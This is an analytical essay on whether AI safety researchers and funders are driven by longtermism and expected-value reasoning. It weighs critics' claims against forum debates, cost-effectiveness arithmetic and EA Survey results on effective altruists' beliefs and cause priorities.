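# What Motivates AI Safety Researchers and Funders: The Survey and Interview Evidence

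## What views do critics attribute to AI safety researchers?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns very capable systems, which their makers might be unable to control or which might help someone build a weapon. The people who do this work include engineers at AI companies, academics and the staff of non-profit organisations, some of which depend on grants from wealthy donors.

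Critics often attribute the priorities of people in AI safety to a moral philosophy that puts the far future ahead of the present. According to these critics, people in the field believe that so many people might live in the future that even a tiny reduction in the chance of human extinction matters more than addressing poverty, disease or discrimination today. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a stereotype, which they do not endorse, that includes the claim that alignment (the technical work of making AI systems pursue intended goals) "is motivated by Effective Altruism and longtermism".

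Whether this charge is true of people in the field is an empirical question. Asking it properly requires separate terms for the views the charge combines, because a person can hold one without the others.

### The vocabulary

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on what they find. Some give to malaria charities, some campaign against factory farming, and some work on AI.

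Longtermism, an ethical view with many adherents in that movement, is standardly defined as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses this wording. The definition allows for other key priorities, but strong longtermism leaves much less room for them. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as the view that nothing about what we do now matters more than its effect on the far future, which they take to begin roughly a century from now. They distinguish a claim about value from a claim about duty. The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The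 claim about duty is that far-future effects matter most to what we ought to do.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Under the second part of this definition, a dictatorship that could never end would count as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

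EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A risk-neutral person ranks options by that sum alone, even when the option at the top will probably achieve nothing.

A donor with $4 million could save about 1,000 lives with insecticide-treated bednets, since Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life this way costs around $4,000. Suppose the same money could instead fund a research programme with a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing human extinction. (The probability is invented; nobody has measured such a thing.) If the donor counts only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the programme saves 800 lives in expectation, fewer than the bednets. If the donor also counts future people and assumes there will be 100 trillion of them, the smallest of six scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, the programme saves ten million lives in expectation, ten thousand times as many as the bednets. A risk-neutral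 donor who counts future people would therefore fund the research, knowing that it will almost certainly make no difference.

The donor chooses the research over bednets only because the donor both counts future people and accepts very long odds. But the result also depends on the made-up probability. At one in a million, the research would save 8,000 of the people alive today in expectation, and the donor would choose it even without counting future people. This is a simple version of the present-lives case, the argument for reducing AI risk that counts only people alive now or soon.

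"The critics' frame" here means longtermism combined with expected-value reasoning, though the two can be held separately. Greaves and MacAskill leave expected value out of their definition of strong longtermism. They adopt it as a working assumption, along with the assumption that value is total welfare, and argue that the case survives if either is relaxed, for instance by allowing for risk aversion. They concede that the case may depend on a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities. This matters because, on their figures, a 0.01% credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the expected size of the future, so many that one's other beliefs hardly affect the total.

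### What the critics wrote

Cremer and Kemp (2021) made a detailed version of the charge in *Democratising Risk*, where they criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach". Both were insiders at the time, one at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the other at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They were criticising existential risk studies, the academic field that covers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI.

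Critics describe the approach as combining three views: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism holds that exploring forms of life beyond the present human one has value. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total well-being, no matter whose it is or when they live. On their account, the three views together imply that a technologically mature future could hold enormous value, mostly in posthuman lives, and that losing it would be an existential catastrophe, which we therefore have an overwhelming duty to prevent.

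This has some odd results, which Cremer and Kemp discuss at length. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2002 and 2013 papers gave the field its standard definitions of existential risk, counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would then fall into the same category as one that died in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find that strange.

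Cremer and Kemp are fairly careful about who they say holds these views. They write that not every publication that uses the approach will "explicitly support every element", though the most widely read ones contain many of them. They call the approach an ideal type because texts and thinkers differ in the specifics but converge in their broad vision, just as one can speak of capitalism although capitalist countries differ. A footnote to the 2021 version adds that the faults they describe apply to whichever elements a given publication relies on. The book version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), also titled *Democratising Risk*, keeps the qualification about publications and the comparison with capitalism.

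Cremer and Kemp rely mostly on citation counts and popular books. By May 2021 Bostrom's two papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. The best-known popular books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, reflect the same outlook. This is decent evidence of what people in the field read and cite, but weaker evidence of what they believe, since people cite a definition for many reasons, including that others cite it. To show that the outlook is rare among people generally, Cremer and Kemp use a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. The survey covered philosophers in general, so it isn't evidence of what existential risk researchers believe.

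The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a broader criticism in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one family of ideologies with overlapping members. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, they trace the "normative framework that motivates much of this goal [building artificial general intelligence]" to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century.

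"This goal" is building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, so the paper's claim about motives is primarily about the people who build AGI. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres drew on primary sources by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and financial links between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that these ideologies "drive the AGI race", but acknowledged that not everyone who works toward AGI subscribes to them. Bristow and colleagues point to the same concession, that the extent to which AI developers and researchers endorse these ideologies is uncertain.

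Gebru and Torres argue that companies building AGI can call themselves "AI safety" organisations and so escape blame for harms their products already cause. They also treat the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse as two aspects of the same outlook. That may be right as intellectual history, but it works less well as an account of motive, because a theory of why people are racing to build AGI doesn't easily explain a researcher who wants it stopped altogether. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the term "TESCREAL" tells us anything at all.

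Newer work applies the charge directly to AI safety. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro follow Gebru and Torres on the ancestry of the AI safety movement and attribute to the TESCREAL group a creed of consequentialism and "total utilitarianism". To show how this creed ranks extinction above racism, they quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Tegmark told the news programme Democracy Now! that extinction "is not something in the very distant future" and that once it happens the other issues cease to matter. Hinton called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat to humanity than bias. Both rank extinction first, which is what Silva and Oduro object to, but neither quotation mentions future generations, and Tegmark's point is that the danger is close.

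Silva and Oduro also used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. But the topics researchers study don't establish their motives. A person might study deceptive behaviour in language models because they worry about the distant future, because they worry about next year, or because the problem is interesting and the job pays well.

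### Texts, people and money

Critics make three different claims about the views they attribute to AI safety researchers: that the field's founding texts express these views, that most people in the field hold them, and that they guide funding. Critics move from one claim to another, usually from the texts to the people, but each claim needs its own evidence.

Testing the claim about texts requires deciding which ones count as founding and checking what they argue from. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and describe it as "heavily influenced" by effective altruism. If those are the field's origins, the claim looks strong, at least for Bostrom. But they also credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper, with turning the philosophers' worries into a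 research agenda. That paper lists five problems, including harmful side effects and systems that find loopholes in their reward, all of which can be stated without mentioning future generations.

It is also a mistake to treat all talk of catastrophe as longtermism. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, as saying that it exists because misaligned AIs "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". Someone who cares only about people now living could agree, because the statement is about the size of the danger.

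Testing the claim about people requires surveys or interviews, with a defined group and some idea of who did not answer. The questions should separate longtermism from risk neutrality, since the bednet example shows that someone can hold one without the other. Even then, a survey of beliefs does not show why people do the work. A longtermist may have entered the field for the mathematics. A parent who thinks AI could kill her children may agree on a questionnaire that future generations matter enormously, but never have thought about them when she changed jobs. Finding out people's motives requires asking them why they entered the field, or whether they would stay if they thought only present lives were at stake, and then deciding how far to trust the answers.

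The evidence for the claim about money is grant records and the reasons funders give. Cremer and Kemp make this claim cautiously, writing that the worldview "appears to resonate with key funders" and citing Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, as an example. In the 2021 version, they also report that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI by December of that year, and they note that not all of it concerned existential risk. Such totals identify the funders but cannot establish their reasons for giving.

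According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres name a group of current and former billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. The group includes both Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, and Marc Andreessen, who published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023, so the total should not be read as a budget for AI safety.

If a field's founders and main donor were longtermists but most of its staff worried about the next twenty years, critics would be right about its founding texts and funding but wrong about what motivates most of the people working in it. They might still be right that longtermism shapes the work through hiring and grants. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2023) had something like this in mind when they described AI safety as a community with shared commitments and overlapping funders.

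### Which people?

"AI safety researchers" is not a single group with a membership list. Surveys have to pick a sampling frame, the list or channel from which they draw respondents, and there are at least five groups they might be trying to reach:

- Effective altruists, whatever they work on. Many have nothing to do with AI.
- Alignment researchers, who do the technical work. Some are effective altruists and others have no tie to the movement.
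- Leaders of safety organisations. They are few, but they decide what other people work on.
- AI researchers at large. Most do not work on safety: on Silva and Oduro's count, safety made up 6.4% of the papers accepted at ten leading conferences in 2025.
- Funders, a smaller group still.

A figure for one of these groups does not describe another. Suppose that 70% of effective altruists were longtermists and that half of all alignment researchers were effective altruists (both numbers are invented). Multiplying the two would not reliably give the share of alignment researchers who are longtermists. The effective altruists who chose AI may be much more longtermist than those who chose malaria, and a survey of effective altruists would not cover the other half of the alignment researchers.

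Safety researchers' views can differ widely from those of other AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The overall average was 3.13, close to neutral. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3.2. Anyone who took the overall average for the opinion of safety researchers would miss how seriously they take these risks. The item measures belief about risk, so it can't show whether respondents are longtermists.

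The boundaries of the groups are also vague. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 were purely about safety, but just 1,233 of them had two or more papers in the collection. The larger count would include a graduate student with one paper on robustness, who may never have heard of longtermism.

Funders pose a different problem, because a headcount is the wrong measure. Nine out of ten funders could reject longtermism while the tenth, who accepts it, gives most of the money.

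## Does concern about AI risk depend on valuing the far future?

Some people may work on AI risk for the sake of those who will live thousands of years from now, and others because AI might kill people alive today. In 2022 members of the effective altruism movement argued at length about these reasons, mostly on the movement's online forum. Most of them took the danger seriously, but they disagreed about how much the case for making the work a priority depends on caring about distant generations.

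### The danger to people alive now

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, complained that effective altruists kept introducing AI risk by talking about people in the year 30,000. He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If those dates are right, he wrote, AI that didn't share its makers' goals might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. People can find that alarming without having any view about what they owe their distant descendants.

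Alexander thought that longtermists and "thoughtful" short-termists would rarely disagree in practice, and he had to invent an artificial case in which they would. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and a donor who counts only those 10 billion people has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would choose to prevent the war, because of all the people who would otherwise never exist. Alexander thought such a choice was unlikely to come up much, because nobody is offering to end the poverty of a billion people with certainty.

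A 23-year-old British man made the argument about his own life in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, which he posted under a pseudonym in July 2022. He combined Cotra's dates with a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if anyone builds AGI, a figure he took from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He calculated a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years and, using British mortality tables, a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else. If he died in that period, the probability that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%, higher than for any single disease or type of accident.

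One commenter noticed that the spreadsheet counted deaths from AI in years when the man might already have died of something else, though correcting this lowered the figure only a little. The commenter also didn't think the 41% should motivate anyone, since it applied only if the man died young, which was unlikely. People who die young are also unusually likely to have been hit by a bus, but that is no reason to worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's disease. Another commenter pointed out that Carlsmith had estimated the chance that humanity would lose power to AI systems, which could happen without everyone dying, so the 3.7% is not really a chance of death.

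The man conceded that self-interest probably couldn't justify the work, because one researcher makes almost no difference to his own chance of survival. He compared it to working on climate change. Even so, he found the thought of danger to himself and the people he loved more motivating than a philosophical argument.

### How small a reduction would be enough?

Even if AI poses a large danger to people alive today, the money spent on reducing it might achieve more elsewhere. Justifying that spending by its benefit to them therefore requires estimating what the money would achieve and comparing that with the best alternative use.

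GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) supplies the usual alternative. GiveWell evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar, and for the money it directed to its four top programmes in 2022–2024 it estimates an average cost per life saved of between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for mosquito nets. A round figure of $5,000 falls within that range. Spending on AI risk then saves as many lives in expectation as spending on these programmes when it reduces the chance of extinction by

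Δp = (B ÷ c) ÷ N

where B is the budget, c is the cost of saving a life elsewhere and N is the number of lives that extinction would cost.

A donor with $100 million could save 20,000 lives through charities like these. Spending the same amount on AI risk would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 2.5 in a million (20,000 divided by the 8 billion people now alive). If the donor also counts a trillion future people, the required reduction drops to about 2 in 100 million, some 125 times lower. Alexander made a similar calculation, valuing a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, or about $30 million of giving to effective charities. He thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

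This arithmetic assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone. If AI systems took control but left people alive, the sum would include no loss unless the donor decided how bad such a life would be. The arithmetic also assumes that the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill people who are alive today, and that the money would reduce the risk, although some safety research might speed up AI development and increase it. The trillion-person version further assumes that those people would live if humanity survived this particular danger. It also counts a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death, which many people reject.

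Age matters too. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) assumed a world population with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so the average person would lose 32.5 years if extinction happened tomorrow. The malaria programmes mostly save young children, who might gain 65 years each. If they do, a donor who counts years of life rather than lives needs twice the reduction in risk, about 5 in a million.

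It is hard to know whether $100 million would achieve even that. Eli Lifland (2022) made a rough attempt at an estimate in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a reply to Alexander and others. He used the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and a guess from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. He assumed the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. It would then lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and save 8 million present lives in expectation, at $375 each. On the same figures, $100 million would cut the risk by about 33 in a million, 13 times the break-even amount.

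Lifland estimated that saving a life through global health costs $4,500 and that an equivalent benefit through animal welfare costs $450. He estimated that AI safety was more cost-effective than either, but thought the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He therefore considered existential risk, global health and animal welfare roughly level, and thought that anyone who strongly preferred existential risk might need to care about future people. His doubt about the estimates seems right, since nobody has measured the effect of safety spending on the chance of extinction.

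Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century from all sources, and estimated that reducing it would cost an average of $9,200 for each year of life saved. Lifland's $375 per life comes to about $12 a year if each person would lose 32.5 years. Malaria programmes that save a child for $5,000 cost about $77 a year if the child lives another 65 years. AI safety is therefore about seven times as cost-effective as the malaria programmes on Lifland's inputs, while reducing existential risk is more than a hundred times less cost-effective than them on Lewis's. Neither Lewis nor Lifland counted anyone in the far future, and their estimates differ by a factor of about 800 because they made different assumptions about the size of the risk and how easily money can reduce it.

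Returns also fall as spending grows. 80,000 Hours calculated in a newsletter that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be more cost-effective than GiveWell's best charities if it cost less than $234 billion. (At $5,000 per life saved, the limit would be about $400 billion.) The newsletter's author, who quoted it in reply to Lifland, thought the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion but the next might cost $100 billion or more. He concluded that reducing existential risk was a contender for the top priority on present lives alone, but would need "moderate weight on longtermism" to be the clear winner.

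All these comparisons set AI safety against the cheapest known ways of saving lives, but most spending isn't held to that standard. The newsletter also reported an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman based on the United States government's typical willingness to spend over $5 million to save one life. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 3.3 million Americans in expectation, so by the government's standard it would be worth up to $16.5 trillion. Lifland accepted the argument but thought it used the wrong standard for altruists, who can choose among the best opportunities anywhere in the world.

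*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who chooses for a whole society and discounts the future by 3% a year, so welfare a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as welfare today, and welfare a thousand years from now counts for almost nothing. Even with the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which the model represents as probabilities of 1%, this planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction. That figure is for removing the risk completely, which no one knows how to do, and is not an estimate of what the next $100 million would achieve.

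A person can therefore think that society should spend far more on AI safety to protect people alive today, and still give their own money to malaria charities.

### When the grounds change the conclusion

Someone who takes the risk seriously may still choose a different career. In a forum thread seeking people who worried about AI but weren't longtermists, one commenter put the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at between 1% and 5%. The commenter valued a one-in-a-million cut in that chance at 8,000 deaths averted, but still preferred other work. They expected to do as much good over a career in other ways, and suspected that most technical safety research sped up AI. They also wanted to put the poor first, and would have considered their life wasted if they spent it on work that turned out to be useless. They said the same risk estimate would have been enough to motivate them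 if they had been a longtermist.

High estimates of the risk, including those that leaders of the field give in surveys, therefore don't settle the choice for someone who isn't a longtermist. They don't settle it for a longtermist who thinks the work is useless either, but a much smaller risk can be enough to persuade a longtermist. According to one reply to Alexander, a longtermist would treat AI as one of the most important problems even if the chance of catastrophe over 30 years were one in a thousand. That is far from obvious for someone who discounts the future by 5% a year.

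People's reasons for concern about AI risk can also affect which work they choose. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill worried that people who cared only about the present generation might decide to build advanced AI faster, because it could give them something close to immortality. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If AI would soon end ageing and disease, delaying it by a year would let about that many people die. Someone who cared only about people alive today would therefore accept the delay only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. A longtermist would accept it for a far smaller reduction.

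MacAskill also worried that people might keep AI under control but use it to lock in bad values permanently. The harm might fall almost entirely on later generations, so someone who counts only present lives would have little reason to work on preventing it. A pandemic shelter for a few thousand people raises a similar issue, because it would hardly change the number of deaths but could allow later generations to exist.

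Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, both thought AI risk mattered but disagreed on Twitter, among the replies to Lifland, about whether the case for it depends on valuing the far future. Altman asked whether the danger that AI could kill everyone wasn't a strong enough argument on its own. Buterin answered that it depended on the comparison. He said the worst nuclear war might kill one or two billion people and extinction would kill eight billion, four to eight times as many, but that counting everyone who would never exist makes extinction incomparably worse.

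### Four combinations

The present-lives case doesn't depend on longtermism, but it still relies on expected value. A donor who pays $100 million for a 2.5-in-a-million reduction in the risk will almost certainly save nobody, and the donation is justified only by multiplying that small probability by 8 billion lives. Someone could reject that reasoning and accept longtermism, or reject both.

| | Reasons from expected value | Does not reason from expected value |
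|---|---|---|
| **Longtermist** | Accepts very long odds because so many future people are at stake. This is the critics' frame. | Thinks we must protect future people because they have rights, or because ending human history would be a special kind of wrong. |
| **Not longtermist** | Multiplies present lives by the change in risk and compares the result with other uses of the money. | Wants to stop AI from killing people now alive, and doesn't calculate whether another job would save more. |

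Floris (2026) defends a form of longtermism that doesn't rely on calculation. He bases it on deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and rights, and argues that even if distant future people are not our moral equals, respecting their rights should be a key moral priority of our time. Alexander, in a comment on Lifland's post, described a less developed view. To the extent that he was a longtermist, it was because he thought human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. He believed that going beyond this intuition would require answering a series of other questions, such as whether extinction would be good because it would end animal suffering, and that in general nobody was doing that work.

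People may have reasons to work on AI safety that don't depend on either longtermism or expected value. A researcher may want to protect herself and her children. An engineer may feel responsible for the safety of what he builds, whether or not his own contribution changes the outcome. Someone else may have promised to help, or think it wrong to do nothing. Many people presumably find the technical problems interesting, and some of them might do excellent safety research without believing that AI is especially dangerous.

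One person may have several of these grounds, each of which would be enough alone. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he was convinced of the importance of AI risk mostly because the risk was very large and very neglected. He thought it would be worth focusing on even with much more modest estimates of how many people it might affect. He had mixed feelings about the claim that creating a good life is as valuable as preventing a premature death, and was less convinced that very small risks deserved the same attention. A questionnaire limited to whether AI risk is a priority would not record these views.

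### Belief, justification and motive

A belief is something a person takes to be true, for example that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. A justification is an argument the person would accept as a good reason for the work. A motive is what moves them to do it. A researcher could believe that the risk is 10% and accept the longtermist argument when a colleague explains it, but her motive for taking the job could have been that she liked her supervisor.

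A person's support for AI safety does not show their motive, because people in all four cells of the table support it, and so do people with none of those views. A survey that classes AI risk as a longtermist cause, as the EA Survey does, groups them all together. Questions about how likely a catastrophe is, or whether future generations matter, record only what people believe.

It would be more informative to ask people whether they would still do the work if one possible reason for it were removed. A survey could ask, "Would you do the same work if only people now alive counted?", but taken literally, this excludes more than the far future. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* points out that a government that ignored everyone who doesn't yet exist would struggle to justify ordinary projects, such as protecting the people who will live on floodplains in 2042. Few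 people who reject longtermism would ignore everyone not yet born. Respondents would also have to imagine having different moral views, which is harder than imagining different facts.

Three questions would do better:

- "Suppose you learned that humanity would die out peacefully in about a hundred years, whatever anyone did. Would you still be doing your present work?"
- "Suppose your career had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction and would otherwise achieve nothing. In another job you would certainly save 100 lives. Which job would you actually take?"
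- "Suppose you became convinced that advanced AI was no more dangerous than ordinary software. Would you want to go on with the same research?"

The question about a peaceful end removes the far future but leaves the danger to people alive now and to their children. People who would still continue the work don't need longtermism to motivate them, whether they care less about distant people or doubt that anyone can help those people. Commenters on *Humanity isn’t remotely longtermist* distinguished between these two reasons, which would be harder to tell apart if the question were how much the future matters.

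The choice between jobs tests risk neutrality. The long shot is worth 8,000 present lives in expectation, so a risk-neutral person would choose it over the certain 100 even if they gave no weight to future people. A longtermist might well prefer the certain 100. The question about ordinary software identifies people who do their jobs for the intellectual interest, the salary or their colleagues, since they would have little reason to leave.

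A person who fits the critics' description would probably leave AI safety work if humanity had only a century left, and would choose a long-odds gamble over saving 100 lives for certain. Someone who fears for people alive today but dislikes gambling would stay in the work and choose to save the 100. The two could easily give identical answers to standard questions about priorities.

Howie Lempel, who had chosen a career in reducing existential risk, once answered a question much like the one about a peaceful end. He wrote on Twitter that if he knew the world would end in 1,000 years, he would probably work on global poverty or animal welfare instead. Lifland read this as a judgement about how easily anyone could reduce existential risk, but Lempel explained that he had been predicting his own behaviour, not saying what he ought to do. He found poverty and animal welfare more intuitively motivating,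 so the case for existential risk had needed to be strong to persuade him, partly for reasons he endorsed and partly for reasons he didn't. He also warned against putting much weight on his original answer, because he had given it about as much thought as people usually give a tweet. Survey respondents may not think much harder about a hypothetical question, so a good survey would also ask what they did before, what other jobs they considered and why they chose this one.

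## How many effective altruists hold longtermist and risk-neutral views?

The largest direct measurement of these beliefs is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two among people involved in effective altruism. Since 2015, the survey has tracked which causes respondents think deserve priority. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities added statements about the ideas behind those priorities, which respondents rated on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About 3,000 people answered the questions on causes that year. Jamie Elsey and David Moss published the results in *EA Survey* (2024).

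### The four statements

Respondents rated four of the statements that are relevant to the critics' framing. The statement on longtermism was that, when people try to do good, what matters most is how their actions affect the very long-term future. The statement on risk began "I endorse being roughly risk-neutral" and went on "even if it increases the odds that I have no impact at all". The other two were "I'm comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact interventions" and a claim that "most expected value in the future" comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings.

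| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The very long-term future matters most | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Roughly risk-neutral | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| Comfortable with low-probability, high-impact work | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| Most future value lies in digital minds | 27% | 43% | 30% |

The statement on longtermism comes close to strong longtermism, so someone who is a longtermist only in the weaker, standard sense could reasonably disagree with it. The share of longtermists in the standard sense is therefore probably higher than 46%, though the survey had no question about that view.

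Effective altruists were divided on this statement. More respondents somewhat agreed, and more somewhat disagreed, than chose the midpoint, and only about one in six was neutral in 2022. When Rethink Priorities repeated the question in 2024, the average answer was close to neutral, but this still reflected large groups on both sides rather than widespread indifference to longtermism.

Slightly more respondents opposed risk neutrality than supported it, yet two-thirds were comfortable supporting long shots. These answers are compatible because a person can back a few long shots alongside safer projects, or be glad that other people pursue them, without ranking every option by expected value. The statement on risk neutrality also included its downside, a greater chance of personally achieving nothing. Some people may accept expected-value reasoning for a movement's budget but not for their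 own career.

The statement about digital minds was the survey's closest match to the posthuman future that Cremer and Kemp describe, and it had the least support of the four. This doesn't establish that people reject such a future, though, because they may have disagreed only because they doubt that computers will ever have experiences.

### How many people hold both views?

The critics' frame requires longtermism and expected-value reasoning together. Elsey and Moss didn't report how many people agreed with both statements, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. They found that answers to the four statements were correlated with each other, with coefficients between 0.21 and 0.47. (A coefficient of 0 means that two sets of answers are unrelated, and 1 means that they match perfectly.)

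If a share p of respondents agree with one statement, a share q agree with another, and r is the correlation between agreeing with one and agreeing with the other, the share who agree with both is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Of the respondents, 46% agreed with longtermism and 37% with risk neutrality. If the two views were unrelated, 17% would agree with both. With a correlation of 0.21 the share is 22%, and with 0.47 it is 28%. The 22% and 28% estimates may be slightly too high, because the published correlations use the full five-point scale, and reducing answers to "agreed" or "did not agree" usually weakens a correlation.

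Roughly a quarter of respondents probably held both views in 2022. The same calculation gives between 35% and 41% if being comfortable with long shots counts as expected-value reasoning. Either way, the critics' description fits a substantial minority of effective altruists.

### Do these ideas predict concern about AI?

Elsey and Moss scored each respondent's priorities by taking their average rating of AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, and subtracting their average rating of global poverty and mental health. This score had a correlation of 0.55 with respondents' average answers to the four statements, which means that the ideas account for about 30% of the variation in the score. In the comments under the report, Moss gave a correlation of 0.457 for the longtermism statement alone, or about 21% of the variation, which he considered fairly strong for a single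 question.

Effective altruists who endorsed the four ideas also tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty and climate change lower. Siobhan Ballan reports the same pattern in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of the 2024 results. This is the best survey evidence for the critics' claim that a particular philosophy leads people to put AI ahead of poverty.

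The ideas were much less closely related to support for biosecurity and nuclear security. This is odd if longtermism works simply by making extinction matter more, since the movement also counts engineered pandemics and nuclear war as existential risks. Longtermists may care about AI in particular because they think it is more likely than a pandemic or a war to kill everyone. People may also worry about pandemics and nuclear weapons without needing a philosophical reason. Respondents in late 2022 had just lived through COVID-19 and were watching Russia's war in Ukraine, but they could only reason about a catastrophe caused by AI.

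Moss favoured the second kind of explanation. He thought the split between the two groups of causes was more "epistemic" than a matter of attitudes to the near or distant future, and he noted that the statement about long shots predicted people's priorities about as well as the one about longtermism. On this view, supporters of AI safety differ from supporters of global health mainly in which arguments they trust. Charities that distribute mosquito nets can cite randomised trials, but a donor who wants that kind of evidence will find little of it in AI safety, however much they care about future generations. In 2024, people who gave AI risk a high priority were also less likely to think the movement should defer to mainstream experts.

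The correlation can't show whether longtermism or concern about AI came first. Someone might accept longtermism and then turn to AI, or start worrying about AI and find longtermism appealing because it supports what they already believe. They might also pick up both from the same friends. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, an earlier edition, reports that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% moved away from global poverty and 54% moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Many effective altruists therefore came to these causes after they joined, which fits the critics' story that the movement's arguments persuaded them, but a change in their beliefs about the danger would explain it equally well.

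Rethink Priorities came closer to asking about motive in a supplementary survey of about 600 people, run from December 2023 to January 2024. It asked respondents whether they would have become involved in effective altruism if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. 57% thought they at least probably would have, while 32% thought it more likely that they would not. Most also said that the movement's philosophical ideas had mattered more to them than its specific causes. But those ideas include using evidence and treating everyone's interests as equal, which many people accept without being longtermists. The questions were also about joining the movement, which is a different decision from going to work on AI.

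### Concern about AI among people who aren't longtermists

By 2024, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty at the top of the ratings. Of about 1,850 respondents, around 70% rated each cause as a top or near-top priority. AI risk was the top priority for 35%, compared with around 30% for global health and poverty. Biosecurity came next, with 62% rating it a top or near-top priority but only 15% rating it the top priority.

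Meanwhile, agreement with longtermism fell by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Such a small change doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, especially since most of the 2022 respondents are not in the 2024 data. More importantly, support for work on AI grew while support for longtermism did not.

The two figures set a minimum for how many people prioritise AI risk without agreeing with the statement on longtermism. Suppose that 46% of respondents still agreed with the statement in 2024, and that all of them rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority. Since 70% of all respondents gave it that rating, the other 24% would be neutral about the statement or disagree with it. They would make up about a third of the people who prioritised AI risk. The true share is probably larger, because some longtermists will have rated AI risk lower.

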